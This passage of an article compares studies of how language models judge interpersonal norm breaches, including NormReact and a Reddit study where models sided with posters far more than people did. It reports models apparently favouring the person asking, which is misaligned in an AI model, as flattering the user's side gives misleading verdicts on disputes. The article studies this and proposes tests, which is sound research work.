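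The models did worse at predicting what onlookers should do than what they would do. The average F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for close relationships and from 0.56 to 0.46 for acquaintances. The researchers suggest that models have learned more about how people usually behave than about what people expect of one another. That is plausible, but "should" can also mean what the rater personally thinks is right, which may vary more and be harder to predict.

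### Lenient about the user, harsh about everyone else

In NormReact, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the violations about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong. The models' predictions that others would punish a breach severely therefore don't simply follow from harsh ratings of the behaviour.

One explanation for the apparent conflict is that models favour the person asking. The Reddit posters are users telling their own side, whereas the people in NormReact are characters with names like James and Patricia. The best evidence is that models often cleared both parties to the same dispute. But if this were the whole explanation, retelling a post in the third person should have turned the models against the narrator. Instead, it mostly led them to divide the blame differently.

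The form of the question probably matters too. Models blamed narrators far less when nobody asked for a verdict, while NormReact required them to predict a reaction. Five of its eight possible actions were penalties, and only one was to do nothing. A model that sometimes guessed at random would therefore predict too many penalties, even if it had no bias toward expecting people to punish. Researchers could test this by offering several mild responses, such as changing the subject or waiting to see whether the breach happens again.

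The human baselines also differ. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people, but the human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts on which the forum had blamed the poster. A second group of readers would probably have sided with some of these posters too, so comparing the models with such a group would measure the models' leniency more fairly.

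NormReact's baseline may have the opposite problem. It records how people expect others to react, and people often overestimate how much others will punish a breach. If the participants did this, the models are even further from real behaviour than the results suggest. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contains more outrage than everyday restraint. The Reddit forum shows how this could happen, since it records the comments of readers who condemn a poster but not the reactions of those who shrug and move on.

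No study has tested these explanations together. Researchers could write about Sandra's headphones from her point of view, from her husband's and in the third person, and ask the same people and models who is at fault and how a friend or a stranger would react. They could also vary whether Sandra knows that she misses what her children say, because people tend to blame accidental breaches less. If the models favour whoever is asking, their verdicts should change with the narrator. If they overestimate punishment in general, they should predict too much of it in all three versions.

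Someone who asks a model about a quarrel can check the answer by describing the quarrel again in a new chat, as the other person would. If the model sides with the narrator both times, its support is weak evidence of who was right.
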